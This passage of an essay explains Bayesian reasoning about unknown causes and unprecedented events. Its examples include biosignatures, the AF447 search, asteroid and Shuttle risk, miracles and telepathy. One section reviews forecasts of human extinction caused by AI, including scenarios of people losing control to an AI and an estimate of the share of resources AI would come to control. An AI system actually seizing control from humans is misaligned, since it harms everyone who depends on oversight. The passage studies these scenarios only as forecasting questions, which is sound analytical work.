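| Prior for supersymmetry at reachable energies | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Credence before the LHC | 82% | 69% | 22% |
| Credence after the LHC | 61% | 54% | 19% |

The optimist and the neutral physicist start with the same prior for supersymmetry and disagree only about the alternatives. The pessimist's credence is lower partly because the pessimist starts at 5%.

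Credence falls only modestly in all three cases, largely because Dawid and Wells assume a 50% chance that the colliders would find nothing even if supersymmetry is true at the energies they consider. They base this on versions of the theory in which many of the partners are too heavy to detect. If that figure were 10% and everything else stayed the same, the neutral physicist would end up at about 19% instead of 54%. The model is useful for tracing how an opinion about unknown explanations affects credence in a known one, but the 1 in 40 is not based on a count.

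### Signs of life on other planets

Astronomers looking for life elsewhere search for biosignatures, which are signs that living things would produce, such as a mixture of gases in a planet's atmosphere. The main alternative explanation for a biosignature is usually a chemical or geological process that nobody has thought of yet.

*Confidence of Life Detection* (Vickers, Cowie and colleagues, 2023) lists several occasions when scientists moved too quickly from "we know of no other explanation" to "it is probably life". In 1957 the astronomer William Sinton argued that features in the light from Mars made plant life there extremely likely, but other researchers later traced those features to a heavy form of hydrogen in the Earth's atmosphere. In 1996 a team argued that a set of features in a Martian meteorite, taken together, pointed to ancient microbes. Over the next 26 years, researchers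 found non-living processes that could produce them. Oxygen in a planet's atmosphere once seemed to have no plausible source except life, but scientists now know of several non-living sources.

A strong imbalance of oxygen and methane is a better candidate, because the two gases destroy each other and something has to keep replacing them. Scientists know of no way to sustain an imbalance as large as Earth's without life. Vickers and colleagues argue that how much weight this deserves depends on how thoroughly anyone has looked for non-living sources. Finding none after decades of searching would be strong evidence, but they think the search has barely begun.

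Bayes' theorem needs the probability of the signal if there is no life. Suppose a planet has a 10% prior probability of life and that life would certainly produce the imbalance. If non-living processes would produce it on 1% of lifeless planets, the posterior probability of life is 92%. If they would produce it on half of them, the posterior is 18%. If we allow any value from 0 to 1 because we don't know the rate, the posterior can be anywhere from 10% to 100%. Vickers and colleagues conclude that there is often no responsible number to use. They recommend the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's approach, which is to rate confidence in words after judging both the evidence and how far experts agree.

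Waiting for agreement gives other scientists time to propose explanations. They did so within two years of a 2016 claim that 3.7-billion-year-old fossils had been found in Greenland. But agreement is weak evidence against causes that no expert has imagined. Vickers and colleagues acknowledge that a whole community might be too confident, and suggest that more contact with historians and philosophers of science would help.

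The dispute over the planet K2-18b raised the problem of unknown causes at two stages, first in identifying a gas and then in explaining where it came from. In April 2025 a team led by Nikku Madhusudhan at Cambridge reported signs of dimethyl sulphide or a closely related gas in the planet's atmosphere. On Earth, living things produce nearly all of this gas. The team put the chance of noise producing a signal that strong at about 3 in 1,000. Luis Welbanks and colleagues then considered more gases and found that many matched the data as well or better. Even if dimethyl sulphide is there, life may not have made it. Scientists had already found it in a comet, and chemists had produced it by shining ultraviolet light on a mixture of simple gases.

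The 3 in 1,000 accounts for noise, but not for other gases or non-living sources of the same gas, so it is not the probability of the signal if there is no life.

### How many planets would it take?

In *The Catastrophic Consequences of Agnosticism for Life Searches and a Possible Workaround*, Kipping (2026) calculated how many planets we would have to survey to solve this problem if we claimed to know nothing about either life or its imitators.

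Let f be the share of planets where life produces the signal, and C the probability that something else produces it on any given planet. A planet lacks the signal only if neither source produces it, so the probability of seeing it is 1 − (1 − f)(1 − C). Kipping assumes a telescope that never misses a signal or reports a false one. He compares the hypothesis that f is zero with the hypothesis that f could be anything from 0 to 1, and counts a Bayes factor above 10 as strong evidence.

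The best possible case for life is that all N planets in the survey show the signal. With a uniform prior on C and no life, this has an average probability of 1/(N + 1). With a uniform prior on f as well, the average comes to

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N + 1)) / (N + 1)

so the Bayes factor in favour of life is the sum in brackets. That sum grows extremely slowly. The Habitable Worlds Observatory, a space telescope that NASA is planning, may survey about 25 planets. If every one of them showed the signal, the Bayes factor would be only 3.9. Reaching 10 would take 12,366 planets, all with the signal, because a non-living process that occurs almost everywhere would explain the results nearly as well as life would.

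With Jeffreys' prior for both quantities, Kipping puts the number at about 44 trillion. His formula for large surveys leaves out some constant terms, and including them lowers the number to roughly 400 billion, which is still impractical.

A realistic survey would do worse, because most planets would probably lack the signal. If 3 planets out of 25 showed it, the uniform priors would give a Bayes factor of about 6 against life, since they make high values of f as probable as low ones.

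These results depend heavily on whether non-living sources could exist on almost every planet. The next table keeps both priors uniform but caps C, and gives the number of planets needed if all of them show the signal.

| Highest value allowed for C | Planets needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3 |
| 90% | 14 |
| 99% | 83 |
| 99.9% | 461 |
| 99.99% | 2,165 |
| 100% | 12,366 |

A uniform prior gives values of C above 99% a probability of only 1 in 100, yet ruling them out reduces the number of planets needed from 12,366 to 83. Kipping rightly objects that nobody could justify a limit of 99.9% over one of 99.99%. But a limit of 90% would be enough for a survey of 25 planets, and it may be justifiable for some signals. If non-living processes produced a strong imbalance of oxygen and methane on at least 90% of rocky planets, the chance that both Venus and Mars would lack one would be at most 1%. This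 argument is weakened by the fact that Venus and Mars are not much like the temperate, watery planets that the telescope would look for.

Kipping's own remedy is to keep the uniform priors and divide the planets into two groups. It assumes that life is more common in one group than in the other, while C is the same in both. If the signal then turns up much more often in one group, non-living sources can't account for the difference. If there are 12 planets in each group, and the signal appears on every planet in one group and none in the other, the Bayes factor in favour of life is about 33,000.

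The evidence can be strong only if the two counts differ by at least seven, and even that isn't always enough. With 24 planets there are 169 possible pairs of counts, and 40 of them, or 24%, give strong evidence for life. The pairs aren't equally probable, so this share isn't the probability of success. The share first exceeds half at 76 planets.

Finding a suitable way to divide the planets is the hard part. The division is useful only if life is more common in one group than in the other, but groups that differ in a way that affects life, such as temperature, probably differ in their chemistry too, and C would no longer be the same in both. Kipping tentatively suggests comparing Earth-sized planets that are alone in their star's habitable zone, where liquid water could exist on the surface, with those that share it with another such planet. If life can travel between neighbouring planets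 on rocks, it should be more common in the second group, and he sees no obvious reason for non-living sources to differ between the groups.

Unknown processes may be more common in one group of planets than in another for reasons that aren't obvious. For example, neighbouring planets pull on each other's orbits, which can heat their interiors and drive volcanoes that change their atmospheres. Arguing that unknown processes are equally common in both groups is easier than saying how common they are, but the argument still relies on an assumption about processes that nobody has identified.

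## Can an event that has never happened be given a probability?

To get a prior probability for an event, we need a record of similar events or a theory that can stand in for one. We often have one of these even for a unique event, and people who say that such an event can't have a probability are confusing uniqueness with the lack of a record. Every trial and every election happens only once, yet each resembles many others. A new type of power station may go on to have dozens of accidents, but it opens with no record.

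### The search for Air France 447

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. After searches in 2009 and 2010 failed to find the wreck, French investigators asked a team of analysts to estimate the probability that it lay at each point on the seabed. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) describes their method.

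The plane stopped sending messages about four minutes after it last reported its position, so the investigators calculated that it couldn't have gone more than 40 nautical miles from there. The analysts combined three probability maps of that circle, giving them weights of 35%, 35% and 30%. The first spread the probability evenly. The second concentrated it near the last reported position, because in nine earlier accidents in which airliners lost control at cruising height, all nine planes came down within 20 nautical miles of where the trouble started. For the third, the analysts started from the places where searchers had recovered bodies and used the winds and currents to trace their drift back to the time of the crash.

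These weights were judgements, and they mattered because the even map puts about 6% of its probability within 10 nautical miles of the last reported position, while the accident map puts about 54% there.

Each failed search then lowered the probability of the places it had covered. The better the search, the bigger the reduction.

| Failed search | Chance of finding the wreck if it was in the area covered | Probability of a covered place multiplied by |
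|---|---|---|
| Planes and ships looking for debris, June 2009 | At most 30% | 0.7 or more |
| Ships listening for the flight recorders' beacons, June and July 2009 | 77% | 0.23 |
| Sonar, August 2009 | 90% | 0.1 |
| Sonar, April and May 2010 | 90% | 0.1 |

After each step the analysts rescaled the map so that its probabilities added up to 1. The 30% in the first row includes an allowance for unknown causes. The analysts calculated that the planes should have spotted debris well before the sixth day, so they assumed a 70% chance that the search had been ineffective for some unknown reason.

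The next search started near the centre of the circle and found the wreck within a week, on 3 April 2011. It lay in an area where ships had already listened for the beacons. The analysts' figures imply that they had given a 16% chance that neither beacon survived the crash. If the wreck was in that area, hearing nothing should have raised the chance to about 70%. The team did doubt the beacons, and gave the investigators an extra map that assumed both had failed. The wreck was in a high-probability part of that map. Welsh (2014), in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"*, points out that the team would not have found the wreck if it had ruled out the area where the ships had listened.

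Welsh also suggested that the team may not have needed subjective probabilities, since it had data from nine similar accidents. Stone (2014), in *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper*, replied that it still did. This seems right, because we can't learn from the nine accidents how much weight they deserve against the drift of the bodies. Stone thinks in hindsight that the drift map alone would have been a pretty good prior, though the team gave it the lowest weight. One successful search is weak evidence that the weights were good. But the US Coast Guard uses the same method every day to plan searches for people and boats, so the method has a track record even though each search is unique.

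### Large asteroids

An asteroid more than 140 metres across could devastate a region. Nobody has ever recorded an impact that large, but astronomers can calculate the chance of one because they know how asteroids move and roughly how many there are. Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, simulated 150 years of orbits for five million imaginary objects, generated from a model of those that pass near the Earth. Three hit the Earth, which gives each object a chance of about 4 in a billion per year. By mid-2023 surveys had found 10,502 real objects of this size. Studies of what surveys miss suggest that this was about 46% of a total of 22,800. Multiplying that total by the chance per object gives an impact probability of about 9 in 100,000 per year, or 0.6% over a 71-year lifetime.

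Three hits is a small sample. If the true average were between about 0.6 and 9 hits, three would not be surprising, so this simulation alone allows anything from 2 to 27 in 100,000. Other methods give similar answers. *NEOMOD 3* (2024) puts the average interval between such impacts at 19,000 to 24,000 years, or 4 to 5 in 100,000 per year. Nugent and colleagues list published estimates going back to 1941, which range from 1 to 50 in 100,000. These estimates have stayed broadly similar while surveys found thousands more asteroids, which suggests that the undiscovered asteroids are much like the known ones. Nugent and colleagues make an exception for objects from outside the solar system, since astronomers had found only two when they wrote.

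Extrapolating from one size to another is riskier. Astronomers used to estimate that asteroids more than 10 kilometres across hit the Earth about seven times every billion years. They based this partly on asteroids about 1 kilometre across, assuming that both sizes follow similar orbits. *Dynamical Origin and Terrestrial Impact Flux of Large Near-Earth Asteroids* (2017) found that the two sizes reach their orbits in different ways, and lowered the figure to about 0.8.

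Modelled and observed rates also differ for small objects, which leave a record as fireballs in the atmosphere. Cheng and Scolnic (2026), in *Asteroids Impacting the Solar System Planets and the Moon. II*, converted four sets of observations into rates for objects more than 10 metres across. The observed rates were 2 to 21 times the modelled ones. Comets may account for part of the gap.

An estimate based on well-understood physics can still be wrong by a factor of ten. That is accurate enough to show that a large impact in any given year is very improbable but not impossible, and many estimates for unprecedented events are not accurate enough to show even that. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 claims about the likelihood of catastrophes that could threaten humanity or civilisation. One common method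 extrapolates from small events to large ones, as with epidemics or solar storms. Another breaks an unprecedented event into steps that have happened before and multiplies their probabilities. For example, a laboratory that makes flu viruses more transmissible could start a pandemic if a worker caught the virus and biosecurity then failed to contain it. Two sets of researchers applied the same simple model to this risk but disagreed about the inputs, and their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million.

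### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle was a new machine, but engineers understood how it worked, and many of its parts resembled parts with track records. After the Shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated. He reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that, by the managers' figure, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

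A safety officer had looked at the record of earlier solid-fuel rockets, the type used for the Shuttle's two boosters. Out of nearly 2,900 flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer estimate for rockets past their early faults, and that special care might bring the rate to a little below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Because the Shuttle had two boosters, its risk from them was double these figures. NASA officials replied that the record came from unmanned rockets, and that a crewed vehicle necessarily had a probability of success very close to 1. The dispute is about whether unmanned rockets are the right reference class for the Shuttle. Crewed rockets may well be safer because people take more care over them, but the officials gave no evidence that this care made them a thousand times safer.

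The Shuttles flew 135 missions between 1981 and 2011 and had two fatal accidents, in 1986 and 2003, according to The Planetary Society's *Space Shuttle, the World's First Reusable Spacecraft*. That is about one accident per 68 missions. If the risk on every flight was 1 in 100, the engineers' figure, the chance of at least two losses was 39%. If it was 1 in 100,000, the managers' figure, the chance was about 1 in a million. This comparison slightly favors the engineers' figure, since Feynman collected the estimates after Challenger. But one loss in the 110 later flights is still about 330 times as probable on the engineers' figure as on the managers'.

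After the 24 safe flights before Challenger, the rule of succession gives a 1 in 26 chance of losing the next one. That estimate requires no knowledge of rockets, but it would have served the managers better than what they believed.

The engineers were probably too optimistic about the early flights. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) recalculates the risk at earlier dates using what NASA had learned in thirty years. The risk barely fell over the first 25 flights, because engineers hadn't dealt with its main causes, but it had fallen almost tenfold by the end of the programme. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) gives Hamlin's figure for the first flight as 1 in 12, while earlier predictions had ranged from 1 in 35 to 1 in 10,000. If the risk was 1 in 12 per flight, the chance of 24 safe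 flights in a row was only about 12%, so either NASA was lucky or the recalculated figure is somewhat high.

Benjamin and colleagues also estimated that, just before Challenger, the actual risk was about five times what a detailed model of the known causes would have given, because engineers had missed some causes or not taken them seriously enough. They found something similar for nuclear power. The first detailed study predicted one core meltdown per 20,000 years of reactor operation. There have been three in about 15,000 years, four times the predicted rate. Two of those came in the first 4,000 years, ten times the predicted rate.

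These ratios roughly show how much the catch-all, meaning causes nobody foresaw, has raised risks above their calculated values. Someone who has calculated the risk of a complicated new machine has some reason to multiply the result by about 3 to 10. We know this only because rockets and reactors have run long enough to have accidents that their designers didn't foresee.

### Human extinction caused by AI

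There are no past cases of human extinction caused by AI to count, and there is no accepted theory for calculating its probability. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments shouldn't rely on any of the probabilities people have given for it. They accept that unique events can have probabilities, but they say nobody can justify these estimates to a sceptic. They think a government needs reasons it can explain before it restricts what people do.

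A forecaster can justify a probability with a reference class, as car insurers do. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that choosing a class always takes some judgement, and that forecasters have found usable classes even for events like the collapse of the Soviet Union. But they think the classes people propose for AI, such as animal extinctions or the industrial revolution, don't help with whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or whether people would lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties.

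A forecaster can also deduce a probability from a theory. On one view, this works for asteroid impacts, unlike other threats to human survival, because impacts are purely physical and there is a record of thousands of small ones. The risk from AI depends on technological progress and on how people govern it, and on this view there is no clear way to model either.

That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, which varies widely from one forecaster to another. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events such as elections, spent months trying to change each other's minds. The median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, and another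 quarter gave 0.25% or less.

Participants barely moved towards each other. In a later study by the Forecasting Research Institute, 22 people who disagreed about AI worked together to find questions that could be answered by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. The concerned group gave a 20% probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%.

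### How long a track record would have to be

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters can't justify an unexplained estimate of a very small risk by pointing to past accuracy, because no realistic track record could show whether they exaggerate such risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event they are asked about. One always reports it. The other does too, except that they report any probability below 1% as 1%, even if it is one in a million. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two forecasters differ on only 1% of questions, and even there their scores differ very little. The logarithmic score penalises forecasters according to how little probability they gave to what happened. Using this score, Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that we would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts from each to be 95% sure that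 the better forecaster scored higher. With the Brier score, which uses squared errors, it would take about a trillion.

These numbers depend on the set-up. The two forecasters answer different questions, so most of the difference between their scores comes from luck in which events happened. If they answered the same questions, most of that luck would cancel out, and roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough. If every question was about an event with a true probability below 1%, roughly 1,000 would be enough, because about 5 of the 1,000 events should happen and the forecaster who never goes below 1% would have predicted 10.

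Testing a forecaster on a thousand questions about rare events is feasible. The test would identify a forecaster who exaggerates small risks in general, but not one who is accurate about floods and coups and exaggerates only the risk from AI. So the calculation doesn't show that the skill can't be measured, and the argument has to depend on the lack of similar cases.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect forecasters to overestimate the risk, partly because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers. The logarithmic score encourages high estimates too, because a forecaster who gives 0% to an event that happens gets an infinite penalty, while one who gives 1% to an event that almost never happens loses very little. Narayanan and Kapoor don't examine why people might underestimate the risk, because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions.

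### How accurate the tournament's forecasters were

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall, and that both groups did much better than educated members of the public. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule predicting no change, partly because many questions were about improbable events that didn't happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's.

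Forecasters were too optimistic about green technology, and most of them underestimated AI. The price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from specialists. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and specialists 24.6%. For example, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by 2025.

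The results give only weak support to the idea that the AI experts were right to be more worried. The four measures all reflect the same general pace of progress, so the superforecasters may have made a single mistake that affected all four. We also can't infer how likely AI is to kill everyone from faster progress alone. Across all 38 questions, the institute found no relation between accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks. The next large group of questions will have answers in 2030.

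### Consistency, calibration and broad reference classes

Rob Wiblin, of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, criticised people who say that the probability of an unprecedented event, such as a total nuclear war, must be 50%. He suggested asking them for the probability of such a war in the next hundred years, in the hundred years after that, and at some point in the two hundred years. Wiblin says that anyone who answers 50% each time has contradicted themselves. Strictly, the three answers are consistent if war will happen in both centuries or in neither, but hardly anyone believes that. If each century has an independent 50% chance of war, the probability of war at some point in the two hundred years is 75%.

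This argument works against the rule of giving everything 50%, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't follow that rule. It also doesn't show which forecast is right, since giving 1% to each century and about 2% to the whole period is just as consistent as giving 50%, 50% and 75%. Nested events are more useful for setting limits. If you think there is a 10% chance that anyone will build AI capable of overpowering humanity by 2100, you can't give more than 10% to such an AI causing extinction by then. The debate is then about how likely the broader event is, a question with more evidence behind it, though not always an agreed answer.

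In the Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, Scott Alexander argues that probabilities for unique events can be judged by the forecaster's record. Forecasters are well calibrated if the events to which they give a 20% probability happen about 20% of the time, and Alexander says that studies often find this in people who use probabilities. He also discusses Samotsvety, a group of successful forecasters who answer questions such as whether a president will be impeached. If they say 17%, he argues, a client who rounds it to 20% or picks some other number will do worse over many such questions.

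This is a strong reply to anyone who says that a probability for a single political event is meaningless. It is much weaker for human extinction, because a record of forecasting elections and impeachments is a guide only to similar questions. The tournament found no sign that forecasters who were more accurate over three years were more likely to hold any particular view of the century's risks. Even excellent calibration at 17% is little evidence that a forecaster can distinguish 0.4% from 0.004%.

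Alexander agrees that probabilities about AI should be "more lightly held" than those about impeachment, but he thinks a number is still the clearest way to state an opinion. Two people can both say "unlikely" when one means 20% and the other 0.1%. He adds that we can separately ask people how much they know, though Narayanan and Kapoor worry about what happens when nobody asks.

The remaining reply is to use broad reference classes despite their faults. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* collects dozens of them to estimate the risks from AI that surpasses human abilities. They include species that died out after humans arrived, dangerous inventions, faulty products and other supposed threats to human survival. The resulting priors range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 for human extinction by 2070, and from 5% to 60% for the share of humanity's resources that AI would come to control.

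The estimate depends heavily on which reference class is chosen. Averaging over other supposed threats to human survival, such as asteroids and engineered diseases, gives a 0.005% chance of extinction over fifty years. Averaging over what happened to other species after a much more capable one appeared gives about 6.7%, over a thousand times as much.

Even within a class, the probability depends on which cases are counted, and someone has to decide which inventions looked dangerous enough to include. Freitas-Groff used Jeffreys' prior for dangerous inventions, none of which has caused human extinction. With that prior, 7 past inventions without an extinction give the next one a 6% chance of causing it, and 80 give it a 0.6% chance, which is roughly the range he reports. Beard and colleagues describe a further problem with records of survival. If an invention had wiped out humanity, nobody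 would be here to count it, so a clean record may be weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

Freitas-Groff answers the complaint that each side can pick its own reference class by arguing that some classes are more plausible than others, and that comparing them shows what a person must believe to reach a high or low number. For instance, someone who gives a high number probably thinks that AI would be to humans roughly what humans have been to other animals. This narrows the disagreement but doesn't resolve it, because his averages for extinction run from 0.03% to 4%, a range that includes the medians of both the superforecasters and the AI experts.

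Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would be worth having whether the risk is large or negligible. They also think that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. But that is also a judgement about probabilities, and it is no better supported by a record of past cases than the forecasts they reject.

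## How strong must evidence be to overcome a very low prior?

Strong enough evidence can lead a person to believe a hypothesis they gave a very low prior, and the odds form of Bayes' theorem shows how strong it must be. If the prior odds are 1 to a million, evidence with a likelihood ratio of a million makes the odds even. The table gives the posterior probability for other combinations of prior and likelihood ratio.

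| Prior odds | Likelihood ratio 10 | 1,000 | 1 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | 9% | 91% | 99.99% | 99.99999% |
| 1 to 10,000 | 0.1% | 9% | 99% | 99.999% |
| 1 to 1 million | 0.001% | 0.1% | 50% | 99.9% |
| 1 to 1 billion | 0.000001% | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 50% |

Several items of evidence can together overcome a very low prior, even if none is strong enough to do so alone. Ten items, each four times as probable if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, multiply the odds by 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576. That turns odds of a million to one against into slightly better than even odds. But we can multiply like this only if the items are independent in the sense that, once we know whether the hypothesis is true, seeing one item doesn't change the probability of the others.

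### The limit set by error

Suppose a laboratory would falsely report a result in one of every thousand cases where the result isn't real. If the result is real, the probability that the laboratory reports it can't be more than 1, so the likelihood ratio is at most 1,000. Someone who started at a million to one against should still be at least 1,000 to one against after reading the report.

Repeating a measurement with the same instrument strengthens the evidence only up to a limit. Suppose an instrument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a permanent fault that always produces the same false reading. If it has no such fault, each reading has a 1 in 100 chance of a random slip that gives the false result. One positive reading multiplies the odds by at most 91, two by 909, three by 999, and a thousand by 1,000. After the third reading, nearly all the remaining doubt is about the permanent fault, which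 further readings from the same instrument can't reveal. A second, equally reliable instrument could raise the limit to about a million if its faults were independent of the first's.

How often people have made errors therefore limits how strongly a report can support an unprecedented claim, just as records of human conduct can supply priors for fraud. The physicist Edwin Jaynes wrote, in a passage quoted in the statistician Andrew Gelman's *Ed Jaynes outta control* (2017), that a reported experiment turns out to have been wrong only about once in a decade. Gelman called the passage "amazing", and the many psychology findings that have failed to replicate refute Jaynes's claim. Even if Jaynes were right and scientists reported 10,000 experiments a year, the error rate would be 1 in 100,000, and a single report would raise a prior of one in a million to only about 9%.

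### Reports of miracles

Hume argued in "Of Miracles" (1748) that testimony can't establish a miracle unless it would be "more miraculous" for the testimony to be false than for the event to have happened. When someone told him that a dead man had come back to life, he would ask which was more probable, that the person was lying or had been deceived, or that it had really happened.

In terms of odds, Hume's test is to believe a report only when its likelihood ratio is greater than the prior odds against the event. This is correct, but it follows directly from Bayes' theorem. In *Hume's Abject Failure*, the philosopher John Earman complains that Hume shifts between several claims, each either banal or implausible. Hume also made the historical claim that no testimony for a miracle had ever been good enough to pass his test.

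Richard Price, who had sent Bayes's essay to the Royal Society, replied that we rightly believe reports of very improbable events all the time. Newspapers mostly print unusual facts, such as the birth of triplets. If a newspaper is right two times in three, two thirds of its unusual reports are true, even though the odds against each event were thousands to one. Price also gave the example of a lottery, in which any particular ticket is very unlikely to win, but we believe the announcement of the winning ticket.

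In the lottery example, one report can overcome a very low prior because a false report could have named so many other tickets. Suppose there are a million tickets, and a witness who is right nine times in ten says that number 79 won. If 79 did not win, the witness must have made a mistake, which has a probability of 1 in 10, and also picked 79 from 999,999 wrong numbers. The report is therefore about 9 million times as probable if 79 won as if it didn't. Multiplying this by the prior odds of about 1 to a million gives odds of 9 to 1 that 79 won. If the witness had bet on 79 and always named that number when reporting falsely, the odds would be only about 9 to a million.

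Price thought the same reasoning applied to a witness who reports that a ball drawn from a heap of 99 white balls and one black one was black. He claimed that if the witness gets colours wrong one time in ten, the report is still 90% likely to be true. But here every mistake about a white ball produces the report "black", and 99 of the 100 balls are white, so the probability that the ball was black is 1 in 12. With 999 white balls it is 1 in 112, the figure Earman gives for the same problem with the colours reversed.

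So the limit depends on how often people would falsely make that particular report, not on how often they are wrong in general. Earman thinks a miracle can resemble either case, depending on the details. Most reported miracles seem closer to the heap of balls, because people who invent or imagine wonders tend to choose from a fairly short list, such as healings and the return of the dead.

In *On Hume's Argument against Miracles* (1838), the mathematician Charles Babbage calculated how many witnesses it would take to meet Hume's condition. He put the odds against a dead man coming back to life at 200 billion to 1, roughly his estimate of the number of people who had ever died. He assumed independent witnesses who are right 99 times in 100. The probability that six of them would all be wrong is 1 in a trillion, one-fifth of the probability of the miracle. If all six report it, the odds are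 about 4.7 to 1 that it happened.

Earman shows that testimony accumulates even from unreliable witnesses, as long as each is more likely to report the miracle if it happened than if it didn't. Suppose each witness would report it 90% of the time if it happened and 60% of the time if it didn't. Each report then multiplies the odds that it happened by 1.5, and 65 such witnesses would overcome Babbage's odds.

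All of this assumes that the witnesses are independent. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the same trick or rumour misled all the witnesses, their combined testimony can't multiply the odds by more than 10,000. The odds against Babbage's miracle would still be about 20 million to 1, whether there were six witnesses or six thousand. Earman says he would not believe in alien abductions even if hundreds of millions of people reported them, though pieces of a flying saucer would sway him. He attributes the similarity of the stories to television and other media.

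### A Bayes factor of 10⁴⁴

The philosophers Timothy and Lydia McGrew combined the evidence from many testimonies in *The Argument from Miracles* (2009), a defence of the resurrection of Jesus. They estimated that each of thirteen disciples was at least a thousand times as likely to say he had seen Jesus alive, and to be willing to die for saying it, if the resurrection happened as if it didn't. Multiplying these factors gives 10³⁹. They added a factor of 100 for the women who reported the empty tomb and 1,000 for the conversion of Paul, for a total of 10⁴⁴. This would raise a prior of 1 in 10⁴⁰ to 99.99%. The McGrews don't claim to have found the overall probability of the resurrection, because that also depends on other evidence about whether God exists.

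The figure of 10³⁹ assumes that the disciples' testimonies were independent, but the disciples knew each other. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion, *A Bayesian argument for the resurrection of Jesus*, remarks that producing a number like this is itself a sign that an argument is flawed. The McGrews concede that the assumption of independence "almost certainly breaks down" for the thirteen, but they argue that dropping it makes their case stronger. They reason that men who knew they were lying would probably give up when they heard that one of the others had been executed. If the disciples encouraged each other to hold firm, the McGrews think the best explanation is that they had really seen what they described.

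That is a reasonable argument against a plot. *Was the Resurrection a Conspiracy?* (2025) takes up the same point with a mathematical model that estimates witnesses' sincerity from their number and how long they kept to their story. But sincere witnesses can be mistaken. The McGrews reply that a shared mistake would require thirteen people to have detailed hallucinations of talking and eating with Jesus, which they consider enormously improbable.

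A Bayes factor of 10³⁹ for the thirteen testimonies requires all the ways they could have arisen without a resurrection to have a combined probability of at most 1 in 10³⁹. That is about the chance of correctly calling 130 coin tosses in a row. If there was a one in a million chance of a common cause that would have produced all thirteen without a resurrection, their combined Bayes factor can't exceed a million, and the total for all the evidence falls from 10⁴⁴ to at most 10¹¹.

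The written sources also limit how strong the evidence can be. The calculation assumes that the gospels record what the disciples claimed, and the McGrews accept that it tells us little if this is false. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that people would have written such accounts even if the disciples never made those claims, the accounts can't multiply the odds by more than 1,000. In a note added in 2025, the McGrews said they now doubt that most liberal and sceptical scholars would agree that the disciples made these claims, but that they can defend the point without such agreement.

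A factor of 1,000 would still matter to someone who already believed in a God who might raise the dead, and so started at odds of, say, 1 to 100, but it would hardly matter to someone who started at 1 in 10⁴⁰.

### Mrs Stewart's cards

In 1954 the British researchers Samuel Soal and Frederick Bateman published a report on telepathy experiments. One subject, Gloria Stewart, had guessed at 37,100 cards, with a one in five chance of getting each right by luck. Luck alone should have given her about 7,420 correct guesses, with a typical error of 77 either way, but she got 9,410.

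Jaynes analysed her score in *Mrs Stewart’s telepathic powers*. He compared pure chance with the hypothesis that telepathy let her guess 25.36% of cards correctly, her actual rate. The data are about 10¹³⁶ times as probable under the telepathy hypothesis. He chose that rate after seeing her score, but this makes little difference. If we spread the probability evenly over every success rate from 20% to 100%, the Bayes factor is still about 10¹³⁴. Even with his prior of about 1 in 10 billion for telepathy, Jaynes would have had to be almost certain that she was telepathic if chance and telepathy were the only possibilities.

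Her score had other possible explanations. She might have used a hidden mirror, the researchers might have made recording mistakes or left out her bad days, or someone might have faked the whole experiment. Jaynes called all of these "deception", intentional or not. Some kinds could make such a score about as likely as telepathy would. The table uses his prior for telepathy and an illustrative prior of 1 in 1,000 for deception.

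| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of the data, relative to telepathy | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 99.9% | 1 in 10¹³⁶ | Practically zero |
| Deception | 0.1% | 1 | 99.99999% |
| Telepathy | 1 in 10 billion | 1 | 1 in 10 million |

The data rule out chance, and almost all of the probability it had goes to deception. The probability of telepathy also rises, but only a thousandfold, because deception initially had a probability of 1 in 1,000. If Mrs Stewart had kept the same success rate over ten times as many cards, chance would have become even less probable, but the last two rows of the table would be the same.

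Jaynes concluded that people who want to convince scientists of telepathy have to make deception less probable than telepathy, and that higher scores won't do this. His suspicion of deception was reasonable in this case, since Betty Markwick showed in 1978 that Soal had manipulated records of his experiments with another subject, Basil Shackleton.

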